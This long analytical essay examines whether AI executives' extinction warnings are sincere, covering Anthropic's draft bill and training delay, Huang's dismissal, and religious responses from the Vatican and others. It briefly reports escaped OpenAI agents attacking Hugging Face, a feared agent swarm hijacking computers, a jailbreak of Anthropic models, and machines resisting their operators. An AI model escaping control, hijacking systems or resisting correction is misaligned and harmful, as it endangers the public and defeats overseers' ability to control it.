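The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely think AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are executives who would make more money if the government approved a few large AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen accepts that many of the warnings are sincere, but he thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want. The result would be *regulatory capture*, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain.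 Andreessen also has a financial reason to oppose such rules, because his firm invests in AI start-ups, though this does not refute his argument.

Altman's 2023 proposal that the US government license the most powerful AI systems fits the theory well, but Amodei's proposals fit it less well. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that are not working on the most advanced models, which is the opposite of what a bootlegger would want. He does support export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese competitors. Those controls would help Anthropic commercially, but we would also expect support for them from someone who sincerely fears that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first.

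A draft federal bill leaked in October 2026 gave a clearer view of what Anthropic wanted in practice. *Politico* published the draft, which the company had circulated to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Both bills would make AI companies submit to outside evaluation for catastrophic risks, but Anthropic's set no standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm to the company and the public from blocking it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of allowing the model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI (the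 most advanced systems).

Hashim also objected that the bill would never have let the Commerce Department set its own standards, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. That reliance on Congress fits poorly with Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello, and worried that they could not keep up with AI.

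Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. He said some ideas, such as those on slowing down, were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence but is unconvinced, arguing that a company that offers lawmakers a weak first draft is telling them it would accept a weak law. Cimino did promise to revise the language on state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

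OpenAI has a similar history. In May 2023, Altman asked senators for a licensing system, and within days he warned that the company might leave Europe if the European Union's rules were too burdensome. *Time* reported the next month that OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI law.

Both companies called for regulation in general, then tried to soften specific rules. That doesn't look much like bootlegging, because a bootlegger would want strict, expensive rules. Ordinary corporate reluctance explains it better. The companies' conduct also counts against the race explanation, because a company that wanted binding limits should have asked for stronger ones when it had the chance to write them. Anthropic's best excuse is that it had reason to distrust the officials who would enforce them, since the government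 had already used export controls against its models that June.

### Does danger sell?

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as threats. For example, someone who warns that an app can control our minds has accepted the company's advertising claim that the app works. Vinsel mostly criticized academics and journalists, but AI executives make both the boasts and the warnings themselves.

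In a 2023 article for Flux, a law professor called doomsaying "great marketing", despite knowing many of the people who had signed that year's extinction statement and thinking most of them were genuinely worried. The professor argued that if AI is powerful enough to end humanity, a business that doesn't use it will surely fall behind. Talking about a hypothetical catastrophe is also cheaper for a company than fixing the errors and biases in its current products.

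Amodei offered his image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a warning, but a customer could easily take it as a product description. Quartz counted 12 uses of the image in an essay he published in January 2026, and read the essay partly as a positioning statement.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, October 2026), Ball goes further and argues that the AI industry imposed the whole story of human extinction on the public. In his account, technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding. They drew on old tales about intelligent machines and presented technical progress as a law of nature that nobody could resist. Journalists then assumed that the people making AI must know best how dangerous it is. Ball suspects that the executives have come to believe the myth themselves, and he does not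 say that they are lying.

The AI industry inherited the story that AI could destroy humanity and gave it a much larger audience, but the history does not support the claim that the industry imposed it. Turing, Wiener and Good all worried about machines escaping human control decades before there was an AI industry, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom and Hawking, who did not run AI companies either. Ball makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone treats AI developers as experts on extinction. Knowing how to train a language model does not make someone good at predicting the fate of a species, and this applies equally to an engineer who is sure that nothing will go wrong.

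If the warnings are advertising, they also carry a business risk. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations could use it. Mike Masnick, writing on the website Techdirt, placed this somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and proper caution, and reported that people in the industry found the tool useful but not magical. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, which Amazon had reported to the government. Still, when a company describes its product as a security threat, officials can more easily treat it as a weapon.

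The warnings also annoyed politicians. In October, shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing'*. The November share sale raised $81 billion, the most any company has ever raised in this way, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The warnings evidently did not scare investors off, though nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without them.

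### Protection from blame

The prospectus for that sale said advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American law requires companies to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to sue later. A careful lawyer might therefore have included this warning regardless of what Amodei believed.

Self-protection is a poor explanation for the warnings executives give elsewhere. People who sue a company for negligence generally have to show that it could have foreseen the harm, and a chief executive's essays about the danger would help them show this. Amodei has also argued against the legal protection that a self-protective executive would want. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from *Part 2* in which Amodei wrote that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a new AI law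 should not shield them. An executive might still hope to point to past warnings after a smaller disaster, but they would be little use after human extinction.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's two essays of autumn 2026 are a good test because he described the danger, asked for something, and then had to decide what his own company would do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that escaped OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by hijacking large numbers of computers. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the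 time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did, but the other two depended on other companies and governments. Amodei expected coordination to give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

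In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist David Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Amodei cannot see the conflict between his morals and his interests. Karpf writes that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

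*Part 2* followed on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. It sketched a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models that cross certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

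This time Anthropic gave something up by delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. It also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

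The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the results as medians that are highly uncertain. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

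Lifland and his colleagues welcomed the essay but wanted much more. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so they would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

### Was it a costly signal?

A *costly signal* is an act that supports a stated belief because it would be expensive for someone who did not hold it. The two or three days measure the effect on AI progress rather than the cost to Anthropic, so they do not show whether the company sent one. A shop that closes on its busiest Saturday loses a lot of money even if its customers go next door.

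Amodei argued that a six-week pause is long when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be a serious sacrifice if Anthropic had been ready to start training, but one LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just finished training some models and was going to spend the time refining them anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check, though another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would probably say so if the pause were fake.

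Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, because rumours that the company had found a way to break encryption had spread over the weekend. It still makes it harder to present the delay as a painful loss.

The transfer of staff is more persuasive. The 100 or so people still moving are only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce of more than 5,000, but they come from the teams that build its models. While they work on security, they cannot improve the company's products, so Anthropic would be giving up a lot just to create an impression.

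A company's record matters more than a single announcement, and in October Calvin and Amodei argued about Anthropic's record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Calvin listed nine actions that he found hard to reconcile with the company's warnings, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the leaked bill. Amodei called some of these ordinary business and admitted that Anthropic could have handled others better. In response, he cited decisions that had cost the company money, such as supporting California's AI safety law, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these costs were substantial but thinks that circumstances left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

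The most damaging item on Calvin's list is that Anthropic dropped the promise in its safety policy to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. But an insincere company would find such a promise too burdensome, so withdrawing it weakens the evidence of sincerity more than a six-week delay strengthens it.

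Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way. If caution attracts talented staff, a cynical company might also take some precautions. The delay and the staff transfers are therefore good evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction. Refusing to stop unilaterally does not show that the fear is fake, since people who feared extinction but believed competitors would continue would refuse too.

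### Executives who see no danger

In September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the warnings as "doomsday narratives" that were irresponsible and had no basis in science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at 0%. He said executives who disagreed "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also preferred existing laws to new AI regulation.

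Huang had sounded less certain a few weeks earlier. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls him saying that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, because a company can lose control of a system without the world ending. But a 0% chance is a very strong claim, even over only four years. Huang would have to rule out every route to disaster to defend it, whereas Hubinger only has to think that some route is fairly likely.

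The publicity explanation does not fit Huang. Nvidia profits from the belief that AI is enormously powerful at least as much as Anthropic does, so if warnings of danger were good advertising, he should be making them too. Self-interest in a broader sense explains his position better, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and a slowdown could reduce its sales. But self-interest can explain almost any position, since critics would have said that Huang was promoting his chips if he had warned of extinction.

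Sincere disagreement is a simpler explanation, and even researchers with similar careers disagree. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun, who spent more than a decade at Meta, thinks the fear is nonsense. People also choose employers that suit their beliefs. Anthropic attracted researchers who were already worried about AI, while Huang came to AI by making graphics chips for video games.

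Self-interest may shape what people sincerely believe about the dangers of AI. Goertzel, who has worked for decades on machines with human-level intelligence, attributes Amodei's call for a slowdown partly to self-deception. It is very convenient for the head of a careful AI company to believe that the world is safer with such a company in the lead, just as it is convenient for a chip seller to believe that there is nothing to fear.

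## What do religious leaders warn of, and why have they joined the debate?

Most religious leaders who warn about AI worry that people will treat machines as persons, reduce human beings to data, worship something they have made, or hand over decisions that a human should answer for. Most do not predict that AI will kill everyone. Some Christians also connect AI with the end times, and a few clergy share Hinton's and Hubinger's fear of losing control. Nearly all the religious leaders who warn about AI regard it as a human product, which puts them closer to the critics of the alien comparison than to Hinton.

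### Dignity and responsibility

The Catholic Church has published an especially long series of statements on AI. Its Pontifical Academy for Life, a bioethics institution, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. The signatories promised to follow principles such as transparency, inclusion and reliability, but nobody can enforce the promise. The Call presents AI as something people design to serve people. Unsurprisingly, it does not mention extinction, since technology companies had to sign it and it came almost three years before ChatGPT. Vatican News' *Archbishop Pegoraro* reports that the academy's president, Renzo Pegoraro, sees "very strong confirmation" of the Call in the current debate.

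The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, sets out a theory of why people and machines differ. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers call a machine intelligent if it produces the responses an intelligent person would, however it produces them.
2. Human intelligence involves the whole person, including the body, relationships with others and the search for truth.
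3. AI therefore has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".
4. Only a person can be morally responsible, so people cannot pass the blame for a decision to a machine.

The third step will not persuade everyone. The Vatican defines thinking so that no machine could qualify, which means no test result could count against its view. It adds in a footnote that even an AI that seemed truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". But the conclusion about responsibility matters more for law, and it does not depend on the third step. A court can hold a bank responsible for its lending program whether or not the program thinks.

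Leo XIV, elected pope in May 2025, devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI (Leo XIV, *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). Speaking to a group of AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October, he quoted the encyclical's statement that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work or responsibility means (Leo XIV, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026).

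Leo concluded that machines are tools, not persons. He opposed giving them rights or legal personality because this could hide who was responsible and leave injured people to confront a faceless entity. His position answers the question Harari put to leaders at Davos in January. Like Leo, Harari thinks AI feels nothing, but he calls it an alien.

Leo's examples were more concrete than Harari's. He said that when officials put someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, they may reduce that person to a piece of data. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under effective human control. He also urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves.

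American evangelicals had reached similar conclusions earlier. In 2019, under Russell Moore's leadership, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI. Dozens of evangelical leaders signed the statement, which denied that technology could have human worth or moral agency. In 2023 the Convention passed a resolution that asked lawmakers to put human dignity at the centre of any regulation. The resolution also urged Christians to approach AI with hope, without fear or uncritical enthusiasm.

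### Idols and golems

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* warns that putting AI in the place of God is idolatry. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seems to, while the idols in Psalm 115 have mouths but cannot speak. It also warns against turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity. People who do so would be worshipping themselves, it argues, because humans design AI, train it on human work and keep it running.

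This is close to an official Catholic reply to the alien comparison, although the note does not mention aliens. Unlike an alien or a demon, an idol has no will of its own, so the danger comes from how people behave towards it, and they can end that danger by behaving differently. Leo seems to have had a similar worry in 2025, when he refused to authorise an AI version of himself that would have given people private audiences.

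The idea of an idol helps explain why someone might ask a chatbot for the meaning of life, but it does not explain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did damage without anyone worshipping them. The Vatican quotes a verse from the Book of Wisdom in which the thing a man makes is dead. But if Russell is right, a machine can resist its operators without being alive or afraid of death.

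The golem, an artificial man in Jewish tradition, is a closer match. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. A language model would have passed that test. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not count towards the ten men whom Jewish law requires for public prayer. Like Leo, he was deciding whether an artificial being could have the legal standing of a person.

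In many versions of the later Prague legend, a rabbi makes a golem to protect the city's Jews and then loses control of it. Wiener took the title of his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* from this tradition. The following year Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, spoke at the inauguration of an Israeli computer called Golem and told the machine and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world. The golem fits the alignment problem better than the idol or the alien, because people make it and it then acts.

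Islam also forbids idolatry, but some recent Muslim discussion has been about who may give religious rulings. In August 2025 Egypt's fatwa authority, Dar al-Ifta, brought jurists from many countries to Cairo to discuss the role of the mufti, a scholar who issues such rulings, in the age of AI. Unlike a mufti, who is accountable to God for his rulings, a chatbot is accountable to nobody. Leo sees much the same problem in giving machines legal personality.

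Some Buddhists have been more welcoming. In 2019 Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, introduced a robot called Mindar, which takes the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, and delivers a sermon on the Heart Sutra. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori had argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974) that robots share in buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom proposed in 2020 that a machine should be ethically as well as technically excellent and help relieve suffering. These examples don't represent Buddhists in general, but they show that a religious person need not see a preaching machine as a rival to the sacred.

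Religious leaders have cooperated despite these differences. Representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, signed the Rome Call in January 2023. Leaders of several Asian religions, including Buddhism, signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. The Call's principles are broad enough that people can accept them without agreeing on what a mind is.

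### The Tower of Babel

Pope Leo warns in the encyclical that the AI race could become a new Babel, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). In Genesis, people who share one language start building a tower to reach heaven, and God stops them by confusing their speech and scattering them. Leo fears the AI race could produce a splendid human achievement that puts power in a few hands, makes truth harder to find and treats people as data.

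In the story of Babel, as in Musk's demon comparison, the people who start the project are to blame, but Babel has no monster. The story therefore suits someone who worries more about AI companies than about the goals AI itself might have. Throughout the encyclical, Leo criticises a way of thinking that values power and efficiency above human dignity. He told the scientists in October that people who see AI only as a race to win may look at nothing but the finishing line and forget those they have left behind.

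The Babel story fits Leo's remedy less well, because God ends the building by making cooperation impossible, whereas Leo wants much more of it. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he called for international institutions to put ethical principles into practice, with shared standards and independent oversight. He also doesn't want every AI developer to stop. In a speech to Catholic legislators, which the Vatican (2026) published in August, he said their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely".

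Readers have disagreed about how alarming the encyclical is. Cusack (2026) notes in the *Catholic Herald* that the *New York Times* found it "disappointingly mild", while *Forbes* read it in almost apocalyptic terms and emphasised the tower. Both readings are understandable, because Leo uses the story of a civilisation's collapse to argue for fairly ordinary regulation.

### Extinction and loss of control

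The encyclical that *Forbes* found so dark does not discuss human extinction. The Vatican had dealt with the subject sixteen months earlier.

| Catholic statement | Existential risk | Being or human product? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call (2020) | Not mentioned | A product that should serve people |
| *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) | Named in paragraph 101, in the part on war | "A creation of human hands" |
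| *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) | Not discussed | A product without a body or experience |
| Leo's address to scientists (October 2026) | Not among his five points, though he mentions systems that nobody can adequately control | "Tools, not persons" |

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican began its discussion of existential risk with autonomous weapons, not with a machine that could outthink people, as Good and Russell had. It reasoned that machines able to kill precisely without human help are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some researchers therefore speak of an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity. It said that this danger "demands serious attention", but it thought the misuse of AI by malicious people was "more immediate and pressing". An earlier paragraph acknowledges the fear that superintelligence could one day "eclipse the human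 person", but calls the possibility hypothetical.

Several people who take the danger seriously were disappointed that Leo did not go further. Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, was surprised to find no explicit mention of catastrophic risk or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* calls the encyclical's language soft compared with that of Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Benanti had written that superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight". The Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, would readily have forgiven the encyclical's weak treatment of work to gain an ally against reckless companies. He considers its omission of existential risk a worse flaw, though a common one in writing about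 the ethics of AI.

Leo could fairly reply that the institutions he wants would help with either kind of danger, because an independent inspector can look for a fault that puts one person out of work or one that threatens everybody. But inspectors mostly find what they look for, and a legislature thinking only of employers and border guards might never ask for a test of whether a system resists correction.

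The Vatican has included people who fear extinction in its discussions of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, co-sponsored the October meeting. Its chairman, Max Tegmark, took part along with Stuart Russell. They are two of the four scientists who imagined the aliens' message in 2014. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes both of them. Russell said the leading developers concede "a good chance that every human being will die" if they reach their goal, and he wanted them to change course before it was too late. Tegmark thought the Vatican could help "steer AI development onto a better pro-human path".

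Pegoraro, speaking for the academy, asked more mildly how people could keep AI at the service of the common good. Leo XIV came nearest to Russell's concern when he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control. That is a reason to prefer safe AI, but it is much weaker than a warning that everyone might die.

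Some American evangelicals have been blunter. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez told President Trump in a letter that they supported AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Some clergy have since signed joint declarations with scientists. British scientists and ministers, however, told the newspaper *Evangelicals Now* that talk of extinction was overblown.

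The 2019 Southern Baptist statement gives a theological reason for staying calm: nothing people create can defeat God's plan or take humanity's place in it. This may reassure believers about extinction, but it does not rule out a disaster that kills billions. Many Christians who trusted God's plan still campaigned against nuclear weapons.

### The Antichrist

Many Christians expect a deceiver, the Antichrist, to rule the world before Christ returns, and they often imagine him using new technology to do it. In January 2019 Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, said on state television that the Antichrist would be the person who controlled humanity through the worldwide web. He was thinking of smartphones, which record where people are, what interests them and what they fear. Kirill was worried about a human ruler with a great deal of data, so his warning is closer to Leo's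 about databases than to Hinton's about superintelligence.

The Book of Revelation, the source of much of this imagery, also describes a beast whose image is given the power to speak. The Vatican cites the verse in *Antiqua et Nova* when it discusses talking machines, but makes no prediction based on it.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has turned the fear of the Antichrist against people who warn about AI. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and newspapers obtained recordings. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

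1. AI, nuclear weapons and other technologies make people afraid of Armageddon.
2. Frightened people will accept a world government if it promises them peace and safety.
3. To keep that promise, the government would have to halt science and control everyone, and nobody could escape it.
4. The Antichrist will therefore come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world.

Thiel said that people in earlier centuries would have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that today he would be someone who wanted to stop science. Thiel named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as examples of this type. Thiel had once been an important donor to Yudkowsky's research institute.

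The second and third steps have some merit. In 2019 Bostrom considered whether some future inventions might be so dangerous that humanity could survive them only with effective global government and extremely intrusive surveillance. A permanent world tyranny would count as an existential risk even if everyone survived. Thiel is therefore also giving an existential warning, and he wants people to weigh it against the others.

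But Thiel moves too quickly from limits on a technology to a government that controls everything. Most states have banned biological weapons by treaty, and no world government followed. The international institutions Leo has described would have to become far more powerful before they resembled the regime Thiel fears.

The columnist Ross Douthat raised a more personal objection when he interviewed Thiel in June 2025. He suggested that an Antichrist who wanted to control the world might well use the tools Thiel was building. The objection is serious because Palantir sells software that governments use to analyse information about people. Thiel also invests in AI and, like Andreessen, would lose money if governments halted its development.

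### The technologists' own apocalypse

Thiel borrowed from the Bible openly. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that some roboticists and futurists had been doing so without realising it. He compared the books of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both groups of writers divided the world into good and bad, felt alienated from the present one, and expected a new world where people would have purified bodies. For Moravec, the bad part was biology, with its slow brains and certain death, and the purified body was a machine that could carry a copy of someone's mind.

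Geraci also thought these promises helped win prestige and money for research. His argument resembles the claim that warnings about AI's dangers help sell it.

Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to the new world. People who warn of extinction also expect a break in history, but they see no salvation unless researchers solve alignment in time. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both the hopeful and the despairing versions, and the distress that the despairing one can cause. Vinge's 1993 prediction, which came with a rough date, fits the pattern well.

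A story's resemblance to religion may explain why it spreads, but it cannot show that the story is false. People also used the language of Revelation to describe nuclear war, which was a real danger. Geraci's comparison is more useful as a reason to be careful, because someone who grew up with stories of judgement and rescue may find a similar story about AI more convincing than its evidence warrants.

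Ancient apocalyptic writers generally described an ending that God had already settled, whereas most people who warn about AI are trying to prevent one. Leo's first point to the scientists was that the future of AI is not predetermined and depends on human choices, and Hinton could have said the same.

### Why religious leaders joined in

Catholic interest in AI grew partly out of the Church's teaching on work. Soon after his election, Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution with the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, which defended fair wages and workers' right to form associations. Leo XIV said AI was bringing another industrial revolution. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, according to Axios.

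The tradition gives Leo much to say about people who lose their jobs, but it may also limit him. Haggstrom complains that Leo never properly asks whether society should still organise itself around paid work once machines could free people from it.

The Church also has a long record of teaching about weapons. In June 2024, Francis told G7 leaders that machines should never be left to decide whether to take a human life. OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that Leo had heard "very troubling voices" in the industry about autonomous weapons that might escape effective human governance. He said these conversations had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed". The phrase therefore came at least partly from a worry about actual weapons, although he has since used it more broadly.

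Clergy also have to respond to the people they serve. The Vatican addressed *Antiqua et Nova* especially to parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and observed in it that some people were turning to AI in search of meaning. Engineers ask religious questions too. Taylor Black, a Microsoft executive who directs the AI institute at the Catholic University of America, told PBS in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) that people who see what the newest tools can do begin to ask what it means to be human.

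A less generous explanation is that the Church is defending its position, since people who take their moral questions to a chatbot may stop taking them to a priest. Axios describes the Vatican as aggressively presenting itself as a central moral authority on technology. Leo made a version of that claim in a June 2025 message to AI executives and experts meeting in Rome. Catholic News Service's *Pope* quotes him as saying that wisdom "has more to do with recognizing the true meaning of life" than with having data, which would give the Church at least as much to contribute as the engineers.

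The test of whether belief came before profit is also useful here. Catholics were writing about work, weapons and idols long before anyone could gain influence by talking about AI, so the Vatican clearly did not invent its concerns for that purpose. A desire for influence may still explain why it has paid so much attention to AI. The Vatican can be sincerely concerned and also want influence, but neither motive makes it an authority on whether a superintelligent machine would escape control.

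### Churches and companies

The Vatican had been talking to technology companies for years before the encyclical. According to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) article *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), church leaders have met executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn for nearly a decade in conversations called the Minerva Dialogues. The American bishops have also formed a task force on AI. Pegoraro's academy held a conference on AI and human dignity with the consulting firm Deloitte.

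Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. He acknowledged that computer scientists could not set AI's ethical limits alone and praised Pope Leo XIV's willingness to deal with the industry directly. Leo XIV (2026) replied in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, thanking Olah and accepting his invitation "to walk together". PBS noted that the pope was criticising AI companies while hosting one of them, and that Anthropic was fighting the Trump administration in court at the time.

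The encyclical inspired a July gathering on AI security risks at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, according to Adibuah (2026) in *Vatican hosts 200+ Nobel laureates, scholars for global AI security summit*. The Vatican also created a commission to coordinate its work on AI across departments. In the Vatican's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, Cardinal Michael Czerny calls the growing dialogue with the technology sector one of the most significant recent developments.

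Through these contacts, Church leaders learn how the systems work from people who build them, and companies look more responsible by appearing beside the pope. But the Church risks softening its criticism of them. Transformer hints at this risk when it asks whether the head of an AI company would rather receive an encyclical about water consumption and data or one about superintelligence.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic softened the encyclical. Its staff talk about human extinction far more readily than Leo does, so the encyclical would probably have mentioned extinction if the company had influenced it.

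## How does a public figure's warning reach the press and lawmakers?

Someone who wants to warn the public about AI can sign an open letter, resign from a company, give an interview or lecture, or join a coalition of organisations. Each of these gives journalists something new to report, even though the warning itself may be years old. People who write letters and declarations usually also ask for something, and what they ask for affects who will sign.

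### Open letters

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 people, including Musk, Harari, Russell and Bengio, had signed when newspapers first reported the letter. The total later passed 30,000, though the organisers had to remove some fake names.

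The pause letter covers propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The last concern is close to the alien theme, and it gave people who worried only about jobs a reason not to sign.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. It called reducing the risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people signed at first, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, none of whom had signed the pause letter. A pause would have stopped their own work, whereas the statement included no specific demands.

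The sentence is also short enough to read aloud in a parliament, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders was still citing it at a panel in the US Capitol in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. He complained that, about three years after the statement was published, there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate.

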